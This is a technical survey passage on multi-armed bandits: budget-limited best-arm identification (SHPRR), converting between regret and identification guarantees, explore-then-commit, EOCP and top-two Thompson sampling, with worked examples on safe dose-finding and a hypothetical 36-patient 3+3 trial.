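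1. The learner pulls the surviving arms in turn, subtracting losses from the phase's budget and adding gains. It stops when the phase has less than 1 unit of budget left or runs out of pulls. One pull can cost at most 1, so the learner never exceeds the budget.
2. It keeps the half of the arms with the highest averages over all the data so far.
3. It adds any unused budget, including gains, and any unused pulls to the next phase's share.

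In the Trap example, an equal share of 48 allows only about 77 pulls in the first phase, so the learner has to discard half of the 256 arms before trying most of them. With $\alpha=0.9$ it can make about 290 pulls, enough to try each arm once.

### Results on simulated arms, captions and advertisements

Nouli and colleagues compared SHPRR with SH-RR and two other identification methods. AT-LUCB pulls both the arm that looks best and the other arm with the highest upper confidence bound, while TTSPRT uses a likelihood-ratio test to choose between a leader and a challenger. Neither was designed for a loss budget, so Nouli and colleagues stopped them when the budget ran out. All the methods benefited from pulls that beat the baseline.

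The simulated problems had a budget of 384, a maximum of 50,000 pulls and 500 runs each. The table shows how often each method found the best arm.

| Problem | SHPRR, best setting | AT-LUCB | TTSPRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap | 93% | 46% | 3% |
| Poly: means fall off polynomially | 94% | 70% | 60% |
| Geom: means fall off geometrically | 73% | 25% | 13% |
| OneSub: one arm at 0.9, the rest at 0.8 | about 90% | 99.8% | about 90% |

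SH-RR found the best arm in 53% of the runs on Trap. SHPRR differs from SH-RR only in how it divides the budget, so comparing them gives the most direct evidence for front-loading. AT-LUCB performed best on OneSub, where all the inferior arms are equally good and dropping some of them does not make later pulls use less of the budget.

The other methods did well on easier problems. When Nouli and colleagues lowered the means of all the inferior Trap arms by up to 0.3, AT-LUCB succeeded in 99% of runs and TTSPRT in 97%. SHPRR with $\alpha=0.9$ succeeded in about 93% or more of runs throughout. SHPRR's advantage therefore appears mainly when a few arms are close to the best one.

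The experiments also used votes from three *New Yorker* caption contests with between 3,000 and 6,000 captions each. A pull succeeded if a voter found the caption at least somewhat funny. The baseline was a caption at the top 1% mark, the budget was 1.6 per caption, and the learner had at most 100,000 pulls. SHPRR with $\alpha=0.5$ found the funniest caption in 53% of runs on one contest and 72% on another, more often than any rival method. On the third, $\alpha=0.9$ did best, but it reduced success on the first two.

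The advertising data came from the company Criteo. Each arm was a campaign, and the reward was the value of the sales attributed to it. The best campaign had an average reward of only 0.015, so the differences between campaigns were hard to detect. With $\alpha=0.5$, SHPRR found the best campaign in 72% of runs.

Nouli and colleagues then varied the budget and the baseline on the same data. When the best campaign was the baseline, no arm could add to the budget on average, and SHPRR reached a 77% success rate with the largest budget. With a less demanding baseline, it reached the same success rate and used a smaller share of its budget than AT-LUCB and TTSPRT did.

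The best value of $\alpha$ is known only after the experiment, so the results for the best setting somewhat overstate how well the method would do in practice. Fixing $\alpha$ at 0.5 is a fairer test, and with that setting the method beat every rival on all but one of the simulated and real problems.

### A guarantee without a matching lower bound

Nouli and colleagues prove that, if the budgets are large enough, the error probability is at most

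$$7(\log_2 K)^2\exp\Big(-\frac{\min_q \tau_q\,\Delta_{n_q/4+1}^2}{8(\log_2 K)^2}\Big), \qquad \tau_q=\min\Big\{\frac{T}{n_q\log_2K},\;\frac{B_q}{6\,n_q\,\Delta_{2n_q}}\Big\} .$$

Here $\Delta_j$ is the value gap of the $j$-th best arm, $\Delta_{2K}=1$, and the numerator uses $\Delta_2$ for the last phase. $\tau_q$ is a cautious estimate of how many pulls each arm gets in phase $q$. The gap in its denominator falls as the number of arms falls, because the proof shows that the average gap of the surviving arms is very likely at most $3\Delta_{2n_q}$. The bound therefore reflects the smaller average loss from exploring as arms are eliminated.

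The theorem covers a version of SHPRR that evaluates arms using only the current phase's data, while the version in the experiments uses all the data. The theorem also requires $\tau_q$ to be at least about $19(\log_2K)^2/\Delta_{n_q/4+1}^2$ in each phase. For Trap with 256 arms, this requires a limit of more than 60 million pulls, while the limit in the experiments was 50,000. The evidence for SHPRR at realistic budgets is therefore experimental.

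There is also no matching lower bound, so a different method might need a much smaller budget. The usual proofs derive a minimum total loss from the amount of evidence required, but this fails when some pulls have negative loss, meaning they earn more than the baseline.

Such a bound does exist when costs cannot be negative. *Cost-Aware Optimal Pairwise Pure Exploration* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives each arm its own cost and studies how to identify the best arm with fixed confidence at the lowest total cost. Its lower bound has the same form as the one for the number of trials, except that the evidence from each pull is divided by the cost of that pull. The paper's algorithm, CAET, comes close to the bound as the permitted error shrinks. If an arm's cost is its value gap, the total cost is the regret before stopping, which Double KL-UCB also minimises. Neither method keeps losses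 below a preset budget.

### What happens to spare budget

Conservative UCB uses its credit only to allow exploration. Once it has ample credit, it behaves like ordinary UCB and rarely pulls inferior arms. In the website example, an arm with a mean of 0.6 adds 0.15 to the credit per round, or 1,500 over 10,000 rounds, and the learner uses almost none of it. SCLTS doesn't accumulate credit because each round must meet the limit on its own.

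SHPRR uses spare budget to gather more evidence. On Trap, the last phase may compare the arm at 0.9 with one at 0.8. Each pair of pulls then adds 0.1 to the budget on average, so the learner can continue until it reaches its pull limit, giving each arm about 3,125 pulls. This even split has a regret of about 312, compared with about 20 for a low-regret learner over the same number of rounds. Neither approach loses anything on average against the baseline of 0.8, so the budget does not discourage the even split.

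## Converting one guarantee into the other, and choosing between them

An experimenter who has kept regret low may still have to name a single action, perhaps for a regulator, and an action chosen in an identification trial may stay in use for years, so its total loss matters too. A guarantee for either goal implies one for the other, but the converted guarantee is weaker, and a safety limit can weaken it further.

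### From regret to a recommendation

The simplest conversion picks one of the $T$ rounds uniformly at random and recommends the action played in it, which gives an expected simple regret of $\mathbb{E}[R_T]/T$. If every action in the run was safe, the recommended action is safe, so the learner doesn't need a separate safety test.

For a finite list of arms, this also limits the probability of naming the wrong one. Let $\Delta_{\min}$ be the smallest value gap of any safe arm other than $a^*$. If every round was safe, a wrong recommendation has a simple regret of at least $\Delta_{\min}$, and Markov's inequality gives

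$$\Pr(\hat a_T \ne a^*) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[s_T]}{\Delta_{\min}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_T]}{T\,\Delta_{\min}} .$$

Suppose two safe arms have normal rewards with variance 1 and means 0.5 apart. A regret-optimal learner has regret of about $4\log T$, so the bound is $8\log T/T$. The table compares the number of trials this route needs with $32\log(1/\delta)$, the leading term for a fixed-confidence test that samples both arms equally.

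| Tolerated error | Low regret, random past action | Fixed-confidence test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,120 | 96 |
| 1% | 7,090 | 147 |
| 0.1% | 91,400 | 221 |
| 0.01% | 1,110,000 | 295 |

Up to a logarithm, the middle column grows like $1/\delta$. This growth doesn't come from slack in Markov's inequality, which holds with equality when there are two arms. Recommending the most-played arm instead usually works better, but a learner with asymptotically optimal regret errs with probability at least of order $1/T$ however it chooses its recommendation, so it still needs on the order of $1/\delta$ trials. If the regret guarantee grows like $\sqrt T$, as it does for LC-LUCB, the conversion needs a hundred times as many trials to cut the error tenfold.

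A random past action also has a guarantee only on average, as Liu and colleagues point out, because the draw may pick a poor action from early in the run. In a linear bandit with a convex action set, the learner can instead recommend the average of all its past actions. The reward of this average action is the average of the past rewards, so its simple regret is exactly $R_T/T$ in that run. Its cost is likewise the average of the past costs, so it is within the threshold if every past cost was. Averaging works if a doctor may combine drugs, but not if each patient can receive only one.

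When the learner may violate the limit, small regret says little about whether a random past action is safe. An unsafe arm with a high reward adds nothing to $R_T^+$, so the bound needs a second term for violation. If every unsafe arm exceeds the threshold by at least $g_{\min}$, then

$$\Pr(\hat a_T \ne a^*) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_T^+]}{T\,\Delta_{\min}} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[V_T]}{T\,g_{\min}} .$$

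In the arthritis example with 50,000 patients, doubly optimistic play gave the two unsafe doses to about 883 of them. A dose drawn at random from that run would be unsafe 1.8% of the time.

### From identification to regret

The reverse conversion is called explore-then-commit. The learner identifies the best arm with error probability $\delta = 1/T$ and plays its answer for the rest of the $T$ rounds. If no arm's value gap exceeds $\Delta_{\max}$, then

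$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] \le \mathbb{E}[\text{regret during the test}] + T\,\Delta_{\max}\cdot\frac1T .$$

The last term is at most the loss from one bad round. The length of the test is proportional to $\log(1/\delta) = \log T$, so the total regret is logarithmic in $T$. With two normal arms of variance 1 and gap $\Delta$, the test takes about $8\log T/\Delta^2$ trials. Half of them go to the worse arm, which gives a regret of about $4\log T/\Delta$.

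This is twice the optimal rate. In *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) proved that no stopping rule can remove the factor of two if the learner samples both arms equally before it commits. A learner that commits must rule out the possibility that both true means lie near the midpoint of their estimates, and each pair of pulls provides only $\Delta^2/4$ units of evidence against it. A learner that never commits has an almost exact estimate of the better arm's mean, so each pull of the worse arm provides $\Delta^2/2$ units.

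Garivier and colleagues found the best possible constant $C$ in a regret of $C\log T/\Delta$ for several kinds of learner:

| | Never commits | Commits when the data suffice | Commits after a preset number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap unknown | 2 | 4 | no suitable number |
| Gap known | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |

When the gap is unknown, no preset number of trials suits every problem, because a test long enough to detect a small gap wastes trials when the gap is large.

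The factor of two can shrink with more arms. If the other $K-1$ arms are all worse than the best by the same amount, exploring with Track-and-Stop and then committing has at most $1 + 1/\sqrt{K-1}$ times the optimal regret for large $T$. This factor is 1.33 for ten arms and 1.1 for 101. Garivier and colleagues conjecture that the worst case has two good arms that are much better than the rest, which is almost a two-arm problem.

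The factor may not matter in short runs either. In their simulation with a gap of 0.2, averaged over 400,000 repetitions, explore-then-commit did very well at first and started to fall behind only when $T\Delta^2$ was much larger than 10 (here, much more than 250 rounds). *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (Balsubramani, 2026) similarly found that asymptotically optimal methods had less regret than the Lai–Robbins formula gives at every run length tested on published data such as film ratings. The asymptotic constant is therefore a poor reason for an experimenter with a few hundred patients to reject explore-then-commit.

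### Committing without doubling the regret

The factor of two comes from sampling the arms equally, so a learner can avoid it by exploring differently. EOCP, from *Fast and Regret Optimal Best Arm Identification* (Zhang and Ying, 2023), explores optimistically and then commits pessimistically.

1. Before the trial, the learner sets an evidence level $l$ slightly above $\log T$ and a trial length of $8Kl/\Delta_{\text{lb}}^2 + K$ rounds, where $\Delta_{\text{lb}}$ is a known lower bound on the smallest gap.
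2. During the trial, it plays the arm with the highest value of the average plus $\sqrt{2l/N_a}$.
3. At the end, it commits to the arm with the highest value of the average minus $\sqrt{2l/N_a}$.

A rarely played arm has a wide margin, so a few lucky results are unlikely to make it the final choice. With two arms, the leading term of the regret is $2\log T/\Delta$, the same as for a learner that never commits, and the probability of committing to the wrong arm is of order $1/T$.

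If the learner knows no lower bound on the gap, it can use a variant, EOCP-UG, which stops exploring once it has played one arm about $l$ times as often as each of the others. Its regret has the same leading term, but the bound on its exploration time is of order $\log^2 T$ instead of $\log T$. Zhang and Ying prove that some delay is unavoidable, because any method that chooses its stopping time from the data and keeps its regret within order $\sqrt{\log T}$ of the optimal rate must explore for at least on the order of $\log^{1.5}T$ rounds. Yang and colleagues similarly find that a method with minimal regret before stopping must run for longer than order $\log(1/\delta)$.

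EOCP receives information about the gap in advance, so it does not contradict that finding. It uses this information only to set the length of the trial. A learner that used the exact gap to choose arms could reduce regret to a quarter of EOCP's rate, as the table from Garivier and colleagues shows.

In simulations with two normal arms whose means differed by 0.5 and a million rounds, both versions committed after about 1,000 rounds and had roughly 20% less regret than an ordinary upper-confidence-bound method, which kept returning to the worse arm. An earlier repair called DETC also has the optimal constant in theory, but its regret in these simulations was high. None of these methods has a safety limit. With one, they would have to keep their optimistic exploration within a certified safe set, and enlarging that set would add regret.

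### Regret after the best drug is known

In a safe dosing trial, regret continues to accumulate after the learner identifies the best drug. SafeBAI-Linear identifies only the drug, not its best safe dose, and every patient receives less than that dose while the learner is still searching for it.

Suppose a doctor knows from the start that drug A is the best of the three. Its benefit and harm are both 1 per unit, the limit is 1, and the noise has scale 1. After $n$ patients at doses near the limit, a two-sigma interval puts a margin of about $2/\sqrt n$ on the harm per unit. If the estimate equals the true value, the certified dose is

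$$\frac{1}{1+2/\sqrt n} \approx 1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt n} .$$

Each patient therefore loses about $2/\sqrt n$ in benefit, and over $T$ patients the loss adds up to

$$\sum_{n=1}^{T}\frac{2}{\sqrt n} \approx 4\sqrt T .$$

For 10,000 patients this is 400, or about 370 without the approximation. If the doctor knew the largest safe dose of each drug but not which drug was best, the Lai–Robbins formula would give a regret of only $2\log T\,(1/0.4 + 1/0.8)$.

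| Patients | Regret from finding the best drug | Regret from finding drug A's dose |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 69 | 400 |
| 1,000,000 | 104 | 4,000 |

The figure of 400 is also too low for a learner that guarantees safety in every round, because a two-sigma interval is unlikely to hold in all 10,000 rounds. The loss is about twice as large with the confidence radius of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, assuming one unknown number, prior bounds of 1, $\lambda = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

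A cleverer method cannot remove this loss. Suppose that no dose above 1 is available, and that a second drug does slightly more harm than drug A, $1+h$ per unit, so its largest safe dose is $1/(1+h)$. At round $n$, a learner with a 95% safety guarantee can exceed that dose on the second drug with probability at most 5%. The results of $n$ patients supply at most $nh^2/2$ units of evidence about which drug is being given. The learner needs at least $\mathrm{kl}(0.5,\,0.05) = 0.83$ units to exceed $1/(1+h)$ more than half the time on drug A but at most 5% of the time on the second drug. With $h = 1.29/\sqrt n$ it has no more than 0.83 units, so at least half the time it gives drug A at $1/(1+h)$ or less. Summing half of the resulting loss over 10,000 rounds gives a minimum regret of about 120.

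The two-sigma calculation thus gives a loss within a factor of about three of the minimum for any safe learner. It also agrees with the lower bound of Gangrade and colleagues, which implies that a learner with no violations must sometimes have regret of at least order $\sqrt T$.

With a finite list of doses and clear safety gaps, regret can stop growing. If drug A came only in doses of 0.5 and 0.75, the best safe dose would be 0.75, which does 0.75 units of harm. After $n$ patients at 0.5, the margin on harm per unit is $4/\sqrt n$. The learner can certify the larger dose once $0.75\,(1+4/\sqrt n) \le 1$, which takes 144 patients. Regret is 36 by then and stops growing once the learner switches to the larger dose. If the learner requires an error probability of $1/T$ instead of a fixed two-sigma interval, regret grows like $\log T$, as in ordinary explore-then-commit.

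But a finite list can also be worse than a continuous range. If the drug also came in a dose of exactly 1, that would be the best safe dose, but the learner could never certify it. It would have to stay at 0.75 and lose 0.25 per patient, or about 2,500 over 10,000 patients. With a continuous range, the learner can at least approach the limit.

### Choosing by the length of deployment

An experimenter can choose between the goals by adding up the losses during and after the trial. If a trial of $T$ rounds leads to a recommendation that people will use $M$ times, the expected total loss is

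$$\mathbb{E}[R_T] + M\,\mathbb{E}[s_T] .$$

When $M$ is small, the regret during the trial dominates. When it is large, the quality of the recommendation does.

Suppose a trial has $T = 200$ patients and two safe treatments whose outcomes are normal with variance 1 and means 0.5 apart. An even split gives 100 patients the worse treatment, for a regret of 50, and leaves a 0.02% chance of choosing the wrong treatment at the end. The Lai–Robbins formula suggests that a low-regret method would give about 42 patients the worse treatment, for a regret of 21. The chance of choosing the wrong treatment with that method is of order $1/T$, so 0.5% is a reasonable guess.

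| Later patients | Total loss, low-regret method | Total loss, even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21 + 2.5 = 23.5 | 50 + 0.1 = 50.1 |
| 100,000 | 21 + 250 = 271 | 50 + 10 = 60 |

The totals are equal at about 12,000 later patients. The low-regret method is better for a treatment that a single hospital will use for a year or two, and the even split is better for one that a whole country will adopt. That number depends on the gap, which the experimenter does not know, so it makes sense to repeat the calculation for several plausible gaps.

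Doctors face this choice only if the trial has to end. If they could keep adapting the treatment for all 100,200 patients, the Lai–Robbins formula would give a total regret of about 46, less than either plan. In practice, continuing to adapt takes money and effort, and a regulator may require a decision.

*Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (Qin and Russo, 2024) includes that cost in a model with a population of fixed size. The experimenter can stop at any time and give the apparently best arm to everyone who remains. The total cost is the regret over the whole population plus a charge $c$ for each person in the trial. As $c$ approaches zero, the best plan for a large population approaches the regret-optimal one of Lai and Robbins. As $c$ grows, it approaches the plan that identifies the best arm fastest.

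The charge $c$ affects the best plan almost entirely through one number, the share of the trial that goes to the best arm. Given that share, the experimenter should divide the remaining trials so that the evidence against each inferior arm grows at the same rate, whatever $c$ is. With two normal arms of equal variance and gap $\Delta$, the best and worse arms should receive trials in the ratio

$$\sqrt{\frac{c+\Delta}{c}} : 1 .$$

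For a gap of 0.5, the best arm's share is 59% if $c$ is 0.5, and 88% if $c$ is 0.01.

A small change to Thompson sampling puts this into practice. Top-two Thompson sampling draws arms by ordinary Thompson sampling until it has two different ones, a leader and a challenger, then flips a possibly biased coin to choose which to play. As data accumulate, the leader is almost always the best arm, so the coin's bias sets the share of plays that arm gets. If that share is $\beta \ge 1/3$, the trial is at most $1/(1-\beta)$ times as long as the shortest possible one, and regret is at most $1/\beta$ times the minimum. A fair coin at most doubles both. A share of 90% keeps regret within about 11% of the minimum, but the trial may be ten times as long as necessary.

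In simulations with six arms and a population of 100 million, Qin and Russo found that moving away from ordinary Thompson sampling greatly shortened the trial and hardly changed total regret. So the experimenter can avoid most of the conflict between the two goals when the population is very large. Qin and Russo warn that their theory does not suit small populations, costly trials or treatments with almost undetectable differences. In those cases, it may be better to deploy an inferior arm quickly than to keep testing.

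Their model also has no safety limit, and a limit changes when the experimenter should commit. In the three-drug example, the doctor can settle on a drug early but should keep adjusting the dose. If a hospital treats 10,000 patients with drug A and stops raising the dose after the first 1,000, the first 1,000 patients lose about 126 in total. Each of the other 9,000 receives a dose about 0.063 below the limit. This adds 569, bringing the total loss to about 700. If the hospital kept measuring harm and raising the dose, the total would be 400.

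A large $M$ also multiplies the harm from an unsafe recommendation. The experimenter can account for this harm either by adding a penalty to the total loss, equal to $M$ times the expected excess over the limit, or by requiring the recommended action to pass a separate safety test. The separate test is better if no amount of benefit to some patients would justify exposing others to an unsafe dose.

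### A dose-finding trial with 36 patients

Early clinical trials often look for the largest dose of a single drug that keeps toxicity within a limit. According to Wang and colleagues, bandit work on this problem, such as that of Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere in 2021, allows the trial to test any dose without penalty. A design can then recommend doses accurately even if it exposes many participants to toxic ones, so a comparison of designs should report both the accuracy of the recommendations and how many participants received toxic doses.

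A small hypothetical trial shows how far the two goals can diverge. It tests four doses on 36 patients. The doses cause serious reactions in 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of patients, and the limit is one third, so the right answer is the third dose.

The traditional "3+3" design starts with three patients on the lowest dose.

1. If none of the three has a serious reaction, it moves up to the next dose.
2. If exactly one does, it treats three more patients at the same dose and moves up only if none of them has a reaction.
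3. Otherwise it stops and recommends the dose below. If the top dose passes, it recommends that one.

In the version here, all the remaining patients then receive the recommended dose, as in explore-then-commit. If even the lowest dose fails, the trial ends. The alternative, an even split, assigns nine patients to each dose and recommends the highest dose that harmed no more than two of its nine. Both designs are simple enough for their results to be calculated exactly.

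| | 3+3, then commit | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the right dose | 44% | 55% |
| Recommends the unsafe dose | 9% | 9% |
| Average number of patients on the right dose | 13.0 | 9 |
| Average number of patients on the unsafe dose | 4.1 | 9 |
| Average number of serious reactions | 6.8 | 8.1 |

The even split gives better recommendations, but patients in the trial fare better under 3+3. Neither design ensures safety in every round, and 3+3 reaches the unsafe dose in 53% of trials. A trial of this size could hardly do better, because showing with 95% confidence that the third dose's toxicity is below one third would take about 73 patients on that dose, even if the observed rate equalled the true one.

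The deployment rule can be applied here by counting each patient who does not receive the right dose as a loss of 1. The 3+3 design loses about 23 during the trial and 0.56 per later patient, and the even split loses 27 and 0.45. With 20 later patients, the totals are about 34 for 3+3 and 36 for the even split. With 10,000, they are about 5,640 and 4,560. The even split is better once the drug has more than about 36 later patients, and almost any approved drug would have more than that.

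That count gives a toxic dose the same weight as a weak one. If each patient on the unsafe dose counts as ten, the break-even point rises to about 400 later patients, which is still few for an approved drug. The even split therefore has the better total for most drugs, but it gives the toxic dose to about five more participants, mainly for the benefit of later patients. An ethics committee might reject that exchange however many later patients there are. It would then have to set a safety limit for the trial itself and choose the design with the best recommendations among those that meet the limit.
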